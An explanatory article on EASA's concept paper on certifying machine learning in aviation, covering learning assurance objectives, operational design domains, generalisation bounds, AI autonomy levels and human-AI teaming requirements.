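# EASA's Concept Paper on Level 1 and Level 2 Machine Learning in Aviation

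## Why machine learning did not fit aviation certification, and the first issue of 2021

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) develops the EU's common safety and environmental rules for civil aviation and approves aircraft designs against them. In December 2021 it published a non-binding concept paper on what it is likely to expect of companies seeking approval for safety-related systems that contain machine learning, meaning software that gets its behaviour from example data instead of from instructions a programmer wrote. EASA wrote the paper because the ordinary way of approving aircraft software depends on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, which can't be done with a trained model. The first issue covered systems that assist people. A second, in March 2024, added systems that decide and act while a person oversees them.

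### How aircraft software gets approved

Approval of a large aeroplane starts with a functional hazard assessment, which *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes. Before choosing an architecture, engineers list the functions the aircraft must perform and give each possible failure a severity, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The severity helps determine the architecture, such as whether to use one channel or several redundant ones. It also helps determine the development assurance level, which runs from E, for failures with no effect on safety, up to A, for catastrophic ones. Air traffic software has its own scale, on which 1 is the strictest level.

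The level sets how much discipline the developers must show. It is not a failure rate, because software does not wear out and nobody can measure beforehand how often an undiscovered mistake in it will matter. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, likewise defines assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence and evidence that a product satisfies its requirements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reproduces this definition.

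*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes DO-178C as the primary document by which EASA and its American and Canadian counterparts approve software in commercial aircraft. It sets objectives, with more of them at higher levels. Traceability is central to it. Developers break system requirements down into software requirements, then a detailed design, then code, and record every link in both directions. The record shows that no requirement was forgotten and that no code is there without a reason. Testers then check each requirement and, at the stricter levels, measure which parts of the code their tests exercised.

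If a requirement calls for a warning below 500 feet when the landing gear is up, the code contains a comparison with the number 500. A reviewer can point to that comparison, and a tester can try 499 and 501 feet.

### What a trained model breaks

Suppose a camera system is required to recognise a runway. In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that EASA took up first, the developer collects pairs of an input *x* (an image) and a label *u* (where the runway is). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters *θ* of a function *h<sub>θ</sub>* until its outputs come close to the labels. The program that runs the finished function is ordinary code, which DO-178C can cover. But the function's behaviour depends on the parameters, which nobody wrote and which may number in the millions. No single parameter corresponds to "runway". *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*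 (2021), a survey, states that engineers cannot establish the relationship between requirements and learned parameters. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes the same gap in the code, whose lines no longer map straightforwardly onto requirements.

Measuring how much of the code the tests ran doesn't help either. Processing a single image runs nearly all of a neural network's code, so full coverage shows almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

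Neural networks are hard to certify because a change in the input too small for a person to see may alter the output, so a network that passes its tests may still fail on inputs nobody tested. People often blame a lack of determinism instead. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for example, argues that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output, and that a neural network violates this assumption. This is not quite right for the systems EASA had in view. EASA had already pointed out in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) that a network with fixed weights is deterministic in the mathematical sense, and that "unpredictability" is the better word. Testers of conventional software sort inputs into classes that the program treats alike and try a few from each. Delseny and colleagues note that it is not yet clear how to define such classes for neural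 networks, and without them any amount of testing covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

A deeper mismatch is that conventional assurance treats a wrong output as the result of a mistake that somebody can find and remove, but a learned model will sometimes be wrong even when everyone did their job. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that come with learning itself. The family of functions the developer chose may not contain the true one (approximation error), the training data are only a sample of the world (estimation error), and the algorithm may stop short of the best function it could have found (optimisation error).

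A model can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons. The roadmap describes a network that distinguished pictures of wolves from pictures of dogs fairly accurately by detecting snow in the background. It would have passed a test on similar pictures. Aviation engineers would call this an unintended function, which backward tracing is meant to catch in ordinary code.

Delseny and colleagues looked for precedents for certifying systems that nobody fully understands. One is the Kalman filter, a statistical method for estimating an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Authorities accept it because a dedicated standard prescribes the kind and number of tests, which works because the filter has few inputs and engineers know the physics of the errors. Applying the same approach to machine learning would require a new standard for every function. Another precedent is commercial processors,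 which are so complex that parts of them are practically black boxes. Authorities rely there on long service, wide use and a falling rate of reported defects, but a model trained for one cockpit task has none of these. The precedents therefore do not carry over, at least to neural networks. Decision trees fit certification better, since an engineer can read every decision from root to leaf and turn the tree into detailed requirements. But the large gains on images and speech have come from neural networks, and those are the tasks industry most wants to automate.

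### From the roadmap to the draft, 2018 to 2021

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018. The French avionics maker Thales first approached the agency about a cockpit system with an AI assistant the next month, according to Aviation Today. In its AI roadmap of February 2020, EASA repeated industry's forecast that the first certifications of assistance to pilots would come in 2025 and full autonomy around 2035, and it set its own timetable to match. It promised guidance on assistance in 2021, on collaboration between people and machines in 2022 and on more autonomous machines in 2024, with a final policy by 2028. EASA issued the guidance on assistance on time, but the guidance on collaboration was more than a year late.

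The roadmap also named the missing piece "learning assurance". If a system's behaviour comes from data and training, assessors have to examine whether the data are correct and complete, what biases they contain, how well the model performs, and what new methods might verify it. In February 2020, the roadmap did little more than list these topics.

Much of the content came from two joint projects with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autonomous flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an enlarged edition of the second project's 2021 report, also describes the first project, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. The first project's main product was a W-shaped development cycle, which adds steps for data and training to the V-shaped cycle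 that engineers already followed. EASA called the resulting report a first major step in defining learning assurance. At a symposium in November 2020, EASA (2020) concluded from it that a guarantee that the model will generalise (perform adequately on data it was not trained on) is crucial, and that traditional safety assessment methods still work for neural networks, with some adaptations.

The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and examined a system that uses a camera to detect other aircraft, including those that carry no cooperating equipment. Conventional software cuts each image into tiles, a neural network detects aircraft in them, and conventional software then joins the detections into tracks. Cima and colleagues chose not to use machine learning for tracking because this makes the safety analysis easier. They also studied how to detect inputs unlike anything in the training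 data, and what happens when a developer moves a model from the computers that trained it to the processor on board. Compression and different hardware can invalidate a performance guarantee during that move.

According to EASA (2021), the first project showed that neural networks are feasible in safety-critical applications. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a study of one use case under stated assumptions, with a partner that was developing such systems for sale. The second report also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it should create expectations about any future certification. The two reports were very useful to EASA as a source of methods, but they are much weaker evidence that a real product would pass certification.

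*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* appeared in March 2021, during the second project. It is the white paper of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, and its contributors came from Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and the French railways, among others. Delseny and colleagues first tried to trace how each choice a developer makes, such as how to set a network's initial weights, affects the safety of the whole system. They gave up because training was too opaque, and instead settled on eight properties that a certifiable model should have: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. They regarded the set as necessary but not sufficient. Cima and colleagues found the white paper compatible with the first Daedalean report. The agreement is not wholly independent, because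 Guillaume Soudain, who worked on the Daedalean projects and wrote EASA's concept paper, was also one of the white paper's reviewers.

EASA published the draft of its concept paper in April 2021 and took comments until 30 June. In May, Guillaume Brat of NASA's Ames Research Center went through the draft's objectives, which are numbered statements of what an applicant should do or show. His *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* lists what his colleagues' research could offer for each one, and the result is a patchwork. NASA had a tool called FRET that turns written requirements into formal logic and checks whether any system could satisfy them all. It had Prophecy, which works out conditions on the input under which certain networks provably give the desired output, and several tools for statistical testing and for monitoring in flight. It also had a way to avoid inflated test scores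 on video data. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so splitting them at random between training and testing makes a system score better than it should. The NASA team cut the video into blocks and discarded the edges of the test blocks.

FRET could not express probabilities, although requirements on a learned component are mostly probabilistic. Nobody in the group had yet worked out what characterises a failure in machine learning or how to represent a fault, though a safety assessment needs both. The group was building a catalogue of failure types from past safety reports, but no such reports existed for AI-based systems. Measures of test coverage for neural networks were at an early stage. Brat also objected to the methods EASA suggested for showing generalisation, because they assume that data in service will statistically resemble the training data. That may hold for predicting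 climb rates from large flight records, but it probably fails for finding a runway by camera, where relying on it would lead to overconfidence. Many other rows in the tables were blank, which means only that one NASA programme had nothing to offer there.

### What Issue 01 covered, and its legal standing

EASA published the final text, EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, that December. By then the agency had worked on it for about a year and a half, as EASA noted on its release. It reaches well beyond the cockpit, to air traffic management, maintenance, training, aerodromes and environmental protection, but within those fields the scope is narrow:

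- Level 1 systems only, EASA's class for systems that assist a person
- supervised learning only, which leaves out learning from unlabelled data and learning by trial and error
- models "frozen" at the time of approval, so nothing that goes on learning in service

The last restriction exists because an authority approves a particular design, and a model that keeps changing as it learns is no longer the one it approved. In the roadmap, EASA had called such learning incompatible with current certification processes.

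EASA also expected to limit applications by criticality, restricting those in which the part containing the model needed assurance level A or B, or level 1 or 2 for air traffic software. Designers can sometimes justify a lower level for one item by pointing to protection elsewhere in the architecture, but EASA did not want them to avoid the limit this way for items inside that part.

The paper has no legal force of its own. EASA stated that it was neither definitive nor detailed guidance, accepted no liability for its completeness, and warned that following it does not guarantee approval. An applicant may ignore it and propose something else. But EASA reserved the right to invoke the material in a particular project, which would make the objectives important for that applicant. It could do this, for instance, through a Certification Review Item, the formal document in which the agency and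 an applicant settle a point that the existing rules do not cover. Since no binding rules for machine learning existed, a company planning a product had no better guide to what EASA would ask.

### The four building blocks

The roadmap had sorted the work into four "building blocks", and Issue 01 takes its structure from them.

Every applicant must first complete a full trustworthiness analysis. The applicant describes the system and its users, then assesses safety, information security and ethics. Aviation already required safety and security assessments. The ethics assessment was new and came from guidelines that a European Commission expert group had published in 2019, under headings such as human oversight, privacy and accountability.

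Learning assurance replaces the broken chain. Explainability is the ability to give people understandable and relevant information on how a system reaches its results. The last block, safety risk mitigation, is there because EASA accepted that engineers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough, and that something outside the model must then deal with the remaining risk. The roadmap had suggested keeping a person in command, or monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup when it goes wrong. It also mentioned "licensing" an AI. An applicant can scale the depth of these three blocks to the application, but not the depth of the first block.

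The second issue, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, renamed two of the blocks. While writing the first issue, EASA had noticed that "explainability" covered two different needs. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators want detail about how a model works internally and have time to study it, while a pilot or controller wants something usable at the right moment. When EASA turned to systems that share work with people, it also had to consider how a person and a system cooperate, so it widened the explainability block into "human factors for AI" and kept explanations for the end user there. It grouped the engineers' kind of explanation with learning assurance, added data recording for safety monitoring and accident investigation, and called the enlarged block "AI assurance".

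## Learning assurance: how a developer shows that a trained model can be relied on

EASA asks for evidence about a trained model's data, training and tests because nobody can trace its requirements to lines of code. The *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of the concept paper, defines learning assurance as the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The result should meet its requirements, generalise and be robust. Learning assurance applies to what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, a bounded group of hardware or software items, at least one of which contains a trained model. In a camera-based landing aid, the constituent would be the neural network and the ordinary code that prepares the image and filters the output.

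The conventional V-shaped development cycle runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W-shaped learning assurance cycle goes down and up twice. Developers first work from requirements through data to training, then verify the trained model. Next, they put the model on its target hardware, verify it again and integrate it. The second pass is needed because the model that runs on the aircraft differs slightly from the one tested on the training computers. Issue 01 had the steps in the same order, and Issue 02 added sections on reused models and on models that replace slower physical simulations.

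### Requirements and the operational design domain

The developer first describes the operational domain (OD), the conditions under which the whole system has to work (CO-04). Under DA-03, the developer refines the OD into the operational design domain (ODD), a more detailed version for the AI/ML constituent, and traces the ODD's parameters back to the OD where possible. For the landing aid, the OD might include daylight and a minimum visibility. The ODD adds parameters that affect the camera's images, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Some parameters have ranges that depend on other parameters. The ODD may be narrower than the OD if the model performs well enough only in better weather. Occasionally a range is wider than in the OD, because training on more varied data can improve the model.

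The operational design domain (ODD) determines which data the developer collects, where the measured performance holds and what the system must monitor in service. If a condition is missing from the ODD, it will probably be missing from the training data, the test data and the monitor too, so no test will reveal the omission. EASA's main safeguard at this stage is expert review (DA-07).

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) object that EASA gives no guidance on how to write an ODD, and they adapt a method from self-driving cars. They write the OD as a table in which each row gives an attribute, its range, its unit and whether the system may operate under it. The ODD table adds columns for the statistical distribution of the values and the sensor that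 supplies them. To fill in the ODD table, the developer keeps the OD rows that matter to the constituent's function and converts them into the inputs the constituent receives. Further rows come from sensor characteristics, a model of the domain, and existing standards and data sets.

Werner and colleagues tried this on PYCASX, an experimental collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. For the vertical advice network, an altitude of 10,000 to 66,000 feet in the OD became an altitude difference of up to 10,000 feet between the two aircraft. The ODD table for the horizontal advice network has 18 rows.

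Werner and colleagues compare it with an ODD for the same task from MLEAP, a two-year project to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the project, which Horizon Europe funded and EASA managed. MLEAP's ODD has six attributes: a time, a distance, two speeds and two angles. Werner and colleagues call this insufficient because it does not limit the type of aircraft, so the data could include helicopters, and because it leaves out how fast the aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice.

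These objections are fair, but the DLR table has similar gaps. Werner and colleagues fault MLEAP for giving no distributions, yet they give them for only 7 of their own 18 attributes, all constants, because the rest depend on data still to be collected. They assume that pilots react instantly and that GPS has no error. Their format cannot express ranges that depend on one another, which EASA expects an ODD to capture. They judged that the method fully met 8 of the 11 requirements they took from EASA's objectives and partly met the other 3. Collision avoidance is also a fairly easy test, with a handful of numerical inputs and published standards to draw on, and a camera would be a much harder one.

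### Collecting and checking the data

The developer sets data quality requirements (DA-04), including origin, accuracy, labelling and completeness, and then collects data that match the ODD (DM-01). After labelling and preparing the data, the developer divides them into three sets (DM-06). The developer uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to help choose between candidate models, and reserves the test set for verification. For safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. EASA prefers real data for the test set, with synthetic data for cases such as flight beyond normal limits.

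The developer verifies all this under DM-07, and completeness is the hardest part. EASA suggests, as one method, dividing each ODD parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. This soon becomes impractical, because 6 parameters with 10 intervals each make a million boxes and 11 make 100 billion. A more detailed ODD of the kind the DLR paper calls for is therefore harder to cover. When the developer later confirms that verification is complete (LM-16), EASA asks for an evaluation of performance across all *pairs* of parameters. Eleven parameters form 55 pairs, or 5,500 boxes, which is manageable, but the evaluation can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

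MLEAP found no general way to assess whether a dataset is complete. According to EASA, the project concluded that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work and judgement. One MLEAP tool reduces the data to a two- or three-dimensional plot, where clusters and empty areas suggest that something is missing. Another looks for regions so complex that the data probably under-represent them. Neither tool can show that the data have no gaps. For images, EASA acknowledges that nobody can list all possible backgrounds.

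According to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, the MLEAP Consortium tried its methods on toy problems and then on complex aviation cases, and proposed a generic development pipeline as a practical version of the W-shaped process. Its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval*, expresses the contractor's opinion, not EASA's. The report came out in May 2024, two months after Issue 02, so Issue 02 could draw only on interim results, and EASA left its suggestions on generalisation and robustness open for MLEAP to refine.

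### Training and the generalisation bound

Before training, the developer describes the model's architecture (LM-01). The developer also specifies the learning algorithm, the method for setting initial parameters, the expected performance and the acceptable levels of several kinds of error (LM-02). The training record includes curves showing how the error fell (LM-05). The developer must also show that the training is reproducible and that the chosen family of models suits the task (LM-07), which means it is neither so simple that it misses real patterns nor so flexible that it fits noise in the training data. After training, the developer measures performance on the test set (LM-09) and tests the model against its requirements (LM-10).

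The most demanding objective is LM-04, which is only one line long: the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. Let *E*<sub>in</sub> be the model's error on the training data and *E*<sub>out</sub> its expected error in operation. The generalisation gap is

*G* = |*E*<sub>out</sub> − *E*<sub>in</sub>|

and a bound is a statement of the form

*P*(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ

In words, the gap is smaller than a tolerance ε, except with a small probability δ that the developer drew an unlucky data set.

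Statistical learning theory offers such bounds before any testing. In the version that EASA reproduces, with *n* training samples, the gap is smaller than

√[(*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

where *d*, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. Suppose *d* is one million, which is not extravagant for a neural network. With 100 million training images, the formula allows a gap of 23 percentage points. Getting it down to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA accepts that, for large models, such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. It allows applicants to derive a bound from testing instead, which works whatever the model's complexity but requires a large test set.

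How large? The following worked example is an illustration and does not come from EASA. Take a finished runway detector and a set of test images that played no part in training or choosing it, and count each answer as right or wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, the measured error rate lies within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

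*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,445 images. This number does not depend on how many parameters the model has.

One percentage point is too coarse for most safety purposes. Suppose the developer wants to show an error rate below 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be (1 − 0.00001)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches about 300,000. So 300,000 images without an error are enough to show it with 95% confidence. If the model makes one error, the developer needs about 474,000 images.

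Both calculations assume that the model is fixed. If the developer adjusts the model after seeing the test results and tests it again on the same images, those images are no longer independent of the model. EASA warns that this loop may invalidate the test set, and the developer may then need a new one. The samples must also be independent of each other, so 300,000 video frames from a few dozen landings don't count as 300,000 independent samples.

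The most fragile assumption is that the test samples represent operation. If all the images come from summer approaches, the result holds only for summer approaches, however many images there are. The ODD matters because it is the developer's claim about which conditions the samples have to represent, and in what proportions. Even a representative sample gives only an average error rate, which doesn't show whether a crew can rely on the detector in a particular condition. If one image in a hundred shows fog, a detector that fails on all of those could still have an error rate of 1%.

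Under LM-14, the developer then checks the promised bound on the test set. This check adds little if the developer derived the bound from that same test set rather than from theory.

### Stability and robustness

A model with a low average error can still behave badly near particular inputs, so EASA has separate objectives for this. The developer analyses how much the trained model would change if the training data contained a few different or mislabelled points, or if training had started from other random values (LM-11). The developer also verifies that the trained model stays stable under ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD (LM-12).

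The test cases for adverse conditions (LM-13) include rare combinations inside the ODD, such as snow or fog for a camera, and inputs outside it. They also include adversarial cases, which testers construct to make the model fail and which are not in the requirements. An optimisation program can search for adversarial cases by simulating an attacker, and the developer can add those it finds to the training data and retrain the model.

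Formal methods could do better than test cases, since they prove a property mathematically. EASA calls them promising but notes that they appear limited to *local* evaluations. A proof might show that no small change to one particular image will make the detector lose the runway. Each image needs its own proof, however, and the ODD contains far too many images to prove them all, so the evidence for robustness still comes from samples.

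### From the trained model to the target hardware

A finished model usually has to be converted to run on certified equipment. Developers remove the parts needed only for training, turn the parameters into constants and may change the number format. Each step can alter the model's behaviour, so the developer identifies and validates each one (IMP-04). Changes that affect behaviour, such as removing connections or storing parameters less precisely, are handled in the training stage (LM-06) so that the tests there cover them.

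Existing standards apply to the code and hardware that run the model (IMP-05). They don't fully cover graphics processors, which run most neural networks outside aviation but can have non-deterministic timing and very complex interference between tasks. EASA says graphics processors need new guidance.

The developer then shows that the conversion preserved the model's properties (IMP-06), assesses any differences between the training and target platforms (IMP-07), and repeats the performance, stability and robustness checks on the implemented model (IMP-08 to IMP-10). Next, the developer runs integration tests on the real target platform, and then with the surrounding subsystem and its sensors (IMP-11). Finally, the developer confirms that the verification of the data, the training and the implementation was complete (DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12).

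EASA also permits a company to start from a model somebody else trained, provided it first assesses whether the model's original ODD is compatible with the new one (RU-01) and prepares to deactivate any functions it does not need (RU-03). The company can rely on the supplier's documentation for several training objectives, including LM-04. If the documentation is inadequate, those objectives apply in full, and they will be very hard to satisfy without having seen the training data.

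### The safety assessment

Conventional safety assessments assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. EASA wants the calculation to include a trained model's measured error (SA-01). It suggests that the developer first identify how the constituent can fail. A landing aid, for example, might miss a runway or report one in the wrong place. The developer then chooses performance measures that reflect these failures, converts them into probabilities and adds a margin for the generalisation gap. Conventional software that processes the model's output may reduce the failure probability, for instance by ignoring an error in a single frame. The developer also looks for regions of the ODD where errors cluster. If the margin is too large to meet the safety target, the developer has to constrain the training further or change the system's architecture.

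The procedure is sensible, but the step from error rate to failure probability is weak, because an error rate averaged over test images is not the probability of a failure on a given flight. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

EASA tells applicants who use redundant detectors to check that the detectors' errors are uncorrelated. Two detectors that each fail on 1% of images would fail together on one image in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But if they were trained on the same data, they may fail on the same images, and then the second detector adds almost no protection.

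The assessment continues in service. The applicant decides in advance what data to record (SA-02) and what thresholds to use for detecting when the design assumptions no longer hold (SA-03), for example because the inputs have drifted away from the ODD.

### Development explainability, monitoring and recording

A developer can't tell from test scores that a model relies on the wrong features, as did the network that recognised wolves by the snow in the pictures. Development explainability is meant to catch this. The applicant lists who needs explanations (EXP-01), works out what they need (EXP-02) and documents methods that provide it (EXP-03). For image networks, one such method is a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. EASA offers these methods as examples and calls the field a key area of current research, so an applicant has no settled standard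 to meet.

The system itself must indicate the degree of confidence in its output (EXP-04) and monitor whether its inputs remain inside the ODD (EXP-05). Checking an altitude against a range is easy, but it is much harder to check whether an image resembles the training images, and the detector that does this may also be a trained model.

Under EXP-09, the applicant provides a way to record enough data to reconstruct what the system and its user did. Operators use the recordings to monitor safety in daily use, designers to look for unexpected behaviour, and investigators to explain accidents. For accident investigation, an airborne system needs memory that survives a crash.

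### Remaining risk and the limits on approval

An applicant who cannot meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability decides whether the remaining risk calls for extra protection (SRM-01) and, if so, provides it (SRM-02), usually as a monitor with a conventional backup. This protection must be independent enough of the model, and it cannot make up for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. It also works only if a conventional backup can do the job, which may not be the case for the tasks where companies most want machine learning.

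Even with such protection, Issue 02 keeps Issue 01's rule that supervised learning cannot be used at assurance levels A and B (1 and 2 for air traffic software). Unsupervised learning, in which the model finds structure in unlabelled data, is acceptable only at level D (4 for air traffic software), the lowest in EASA's table. EASA limits supervised learning because there is little operational experience with the guidance and because some of the hardest objectives have no agreed means of compliance yet at the highest levels. The methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature, especially for the bounds in LM-04.

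The amount of testing required supports the same conclusion. For large aeroplanes, the usual targets per flight hour are about 1 in 100,000 for major failures, 1 in 10 million for hazardous ones and 1 in a billion for catastrophic ones, which correspond roughly to assurance levels C, B and A. To show equivalent error rates per sample, a model would have to process about 300,000, 30 million and 3 billion samples without error. The comparison is loose because an image is not a flight hour, but a test campaign could plausibly reach 300,000 samples and not 3 billion. Issue 02 also keeps the ban on lowering the assurance level of items inside the constituent, so designers cannot reduce the burden that way.

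## Issue 02 in 2024: AI levels, human-AI teaming and explanations for the end user

Issue 02 added Level 2 systems, which act under human oversight. For these systems, the applicant must show that the model performs well and that the end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, can follow what the system is doing and take over from it.

In its February 2023 draft, EASA called Level 2 "human-machine collaboration" in one place and "human-machine teaming" in another. In the final text of March 2024, it settled on "human-AI teaming" and gave "collaboration" a narrower meaning. The chapter on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, grew from 21 pages to 35, mostly through new material on teaming and on speech and gesture interfaces.

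EASA noted that most of industry's proposals were for Level 1 and that no compelling Level 2 example existed outside research, so it invented one, a virtual co-pilot called Proxima. The final text added an experimental Boeing system that taxis an aircraft around an airport.

### The AI levels

The classification originates in a 2000 paper on automation by Parasuraman and colleagues. People take in information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out, and a machine can take over each stage to varying degrees. HARVIS, a later research project, distinguished automation that supports a person at a given stage from automation that performs the stage. EASA then divided the second kind by how much authority the end user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval.

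| AI level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Better predictions of climb and descent rates |
| 1B | Helps the end user to decide | Full | A suggested radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the end user can check every decision | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abort |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and acts on them under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
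| 3A | Decides and acts, while the end user can override it when safety requires | Limited, upon alerting | An operator overseeing a drone fleet |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable | A fully autonomous flight |

Issue 02 defines all six levels but has objectives only for the first four.

In the radio example, speech recognition picks a frequency out of the controller's message and suggests it to the pilot, who accepts or corrects it. Even a choice between two options counts as a decision, so this is 1B rather than 1A. In the landing example, the system decides at a set height whether to continue the landing, but the pilot can still climb away. A virtual co-pilot reaches 2B because it takes over some decisions and can exchange tasks with the pilot during flight. The drone operator doesn't monitor every decision and steps in only when an alert shows that one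 of the drones has to end its flight.

The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear than the table suggests. EASA also assigns Level 2A to systems that automatically carry out the user's decisions, for example by setting up the aircraft for an approach. Yet it keeps the radio system at 1B even if the new frequency goes into the avionics automatically once the pilot accepts it.

A system's AI level stays the same throughout its life and is the highest level it can reach. Levels of automation can change during a flight, for instance when equipment fails, but the AI level must be fixed during development because it determines which objectives apply. An assistant that shares decisions with the pilot only in emergencies is therefore always a 2B system. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level. The applicant should not split the system into small functions and classify each one,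 because some may be designed to run automatically without human oversight. The AI level is largely independent of the assurance level, since a 1A system that only presents information can still be safety-critical.

Boeing's taxiing system shows how hard these rules are to apply. It receives a clearance by radio, reads it back to ground control and plans a route. Once the crew has confirmed the route, the system steers the aircraft along it. The crew can override it at any point except the readback, which goes out without a person's approval. By EASA's definition this gives the system some authority, which points to 2B. The use case nevertheless classifies the system as 2A, on the grounds that it matches 2A in every other respect and that one or two features of a higher level should not decide the classification. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that a system's highest capability determines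 its level. Level 2B brings more objectives, so applicants have a reason to argue for 2A.

### Cooperation, collaboration and who does which task

At Level 2A, the end user and the system *cooperate*. The system performs tasks assigned in advance to help the end user reach their own goal, and it reports what it has done. The two do not need a shared picture of the situation. At Level 2B, they *collaborate* towards a shared goal, keep a common picture of the situation and can change the plan and the division of tasks as they go. Communication matters much more at this level because they have to agree on these changes.

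In EASA's terms, the *allocation scheme* is the full set of tasks that either the end user or the system could perform, and the *allocation pattern* is how those tasks are divided at a particular moment. For example, the scheme for a system that manages altitude might include flaps, thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude. In cruise, the system may only adjust speed to hold the altitude, while in the initial climb it may also control the flaps and the aircraft's attitude. The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. The pattern is set in advance at 2A but can change during operation at 2B.

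Suppose a pilot and a 2B system share the goal of managing the flight profile, and the aircraft has to descend. The system takes responsibility for speed, so it controls the throttle and airbrakes. The pilot takes responsibility for attitude and trim, and does not interfere with the throttle. Either could take a given task, but they must not both take it at once, because each might work against the other or leave the task to the other.

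### Explanations for the end user

At Level 1A, EASA asks for nothing new on operational explainability (the kind meant for the end user), because existing rules on interface design are enough. From Level 1B upwards, the end user has to act on the system's output, so the applicant has to provide explanations.

The applicant identifies which outputs need an explanation (EXP-10), then ensures that the system presents each explanation clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11). An explanation is relevant if the end user can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate (EXP-12). For example, if an assistant recommends diverting to another airport, the pilot may need to know which weather source it used and how it weighed fuel against risk.

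The right level of detail in an explanation depends on the task, the situation, and the end user's expertise and trust in the system (EXP-13). A novice may need the full reasoning, while an experienced pilot in an emergency needs only a few words. If the system allows customisation, end users should be able to set the level of detail themselves (EXP-14). Trust is a questionable criterion. EASA reasons that people who trust a system will accept shorter explanations, while those who don't may want more, but people who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss its mistakes, and shorter explanations would give them less to check.

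The applicant also decides when explanations appear (EXP-15) and lets the end user ask for more (EXP-16). The crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies and could startle them if unexpected. In a time-critical situation, an explanation may only be useful afterwards. Training can provide some of the explanation before the flight, so that pilots already know how the system usually behaves.

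The explanation also has to be valid (EXP-17). This may be the hardest of these objectives, and EASA suggests no means of compliance for it. An explanation can be clear, relevant and well timed but still wrong about how the model reached its output. For example, a landing aid might highlight the runway markings when the network had relied on the surrounding grass. This would be worse than no explanation, because it would make the pilot more confident in a result that may be wrong.

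Objective EXP-18 requires training and instructions to include what to do when the monitors report low confidence or inputs outside the operational design domain. EXP-19 requires that the end user learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them.

### What a teammate has to be able to do

The 34 objectives coded HF apply to Level 2. In the cockpit, they extend CS 25.1302, an existing certification requirement that designers of large aeroplanes make crew errors less likely and easier to manage. The EU regulation governing air traffic management has no human factors requirements for equipment design, so applicants there have to rely on research and industry guidance.

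HF-01 to HF-09 deal with teaming, and EASA wrote them mainly for 2B. The system needs its own "situation representation" (HF-01), a term EASA chose to avoid attributing awareness to a machine. This representation covers the environment, the equipment and the end user, and lets the system project what will happen next. The system should use it to improve the end user's awareness (HF-02) and to support shared awareness (HF-03). Where procedures call for a second person to check a decision, the system must ask the end user for that check (HF-04). In the text on HF-04, EASA also expects 2A systems to give feedback early enough for the end user to veto an action.

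Other objectives in this group require the system to challenge the person it works with. In complex but normal situations, it should recognise a poor strategy, propose a better one with reasons and accept a refusal (HF-05). When something has gone wrong, it should identify the problem and its root cause, propose a remedy and state the consequences (HF-06). For example, a system that gives clearances to aircraft by voice should detect that its transmitter has failed and that nobody is receiving them. The system should also be able to propose alternatives and defend them (HF-08), and to change the division of tasks or accept a change (HF-09). For example, a pilot might hand over the radio for the rest of the flight or, when busy, ask the system to do a single check.

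Under HF-07, the most ambitious objective, the system should detect poor decisions by the end user when time is short, then alert and help the user. EASA suggests watching for signs such as stress in the voice. It also accepts that one can judge a decision only by the information the person had at the time, which makes "poor" hard to define in advance. The objective sets no limit on false alarms, although a false alarm during an emergency takes up attention the pilot needs for flying.

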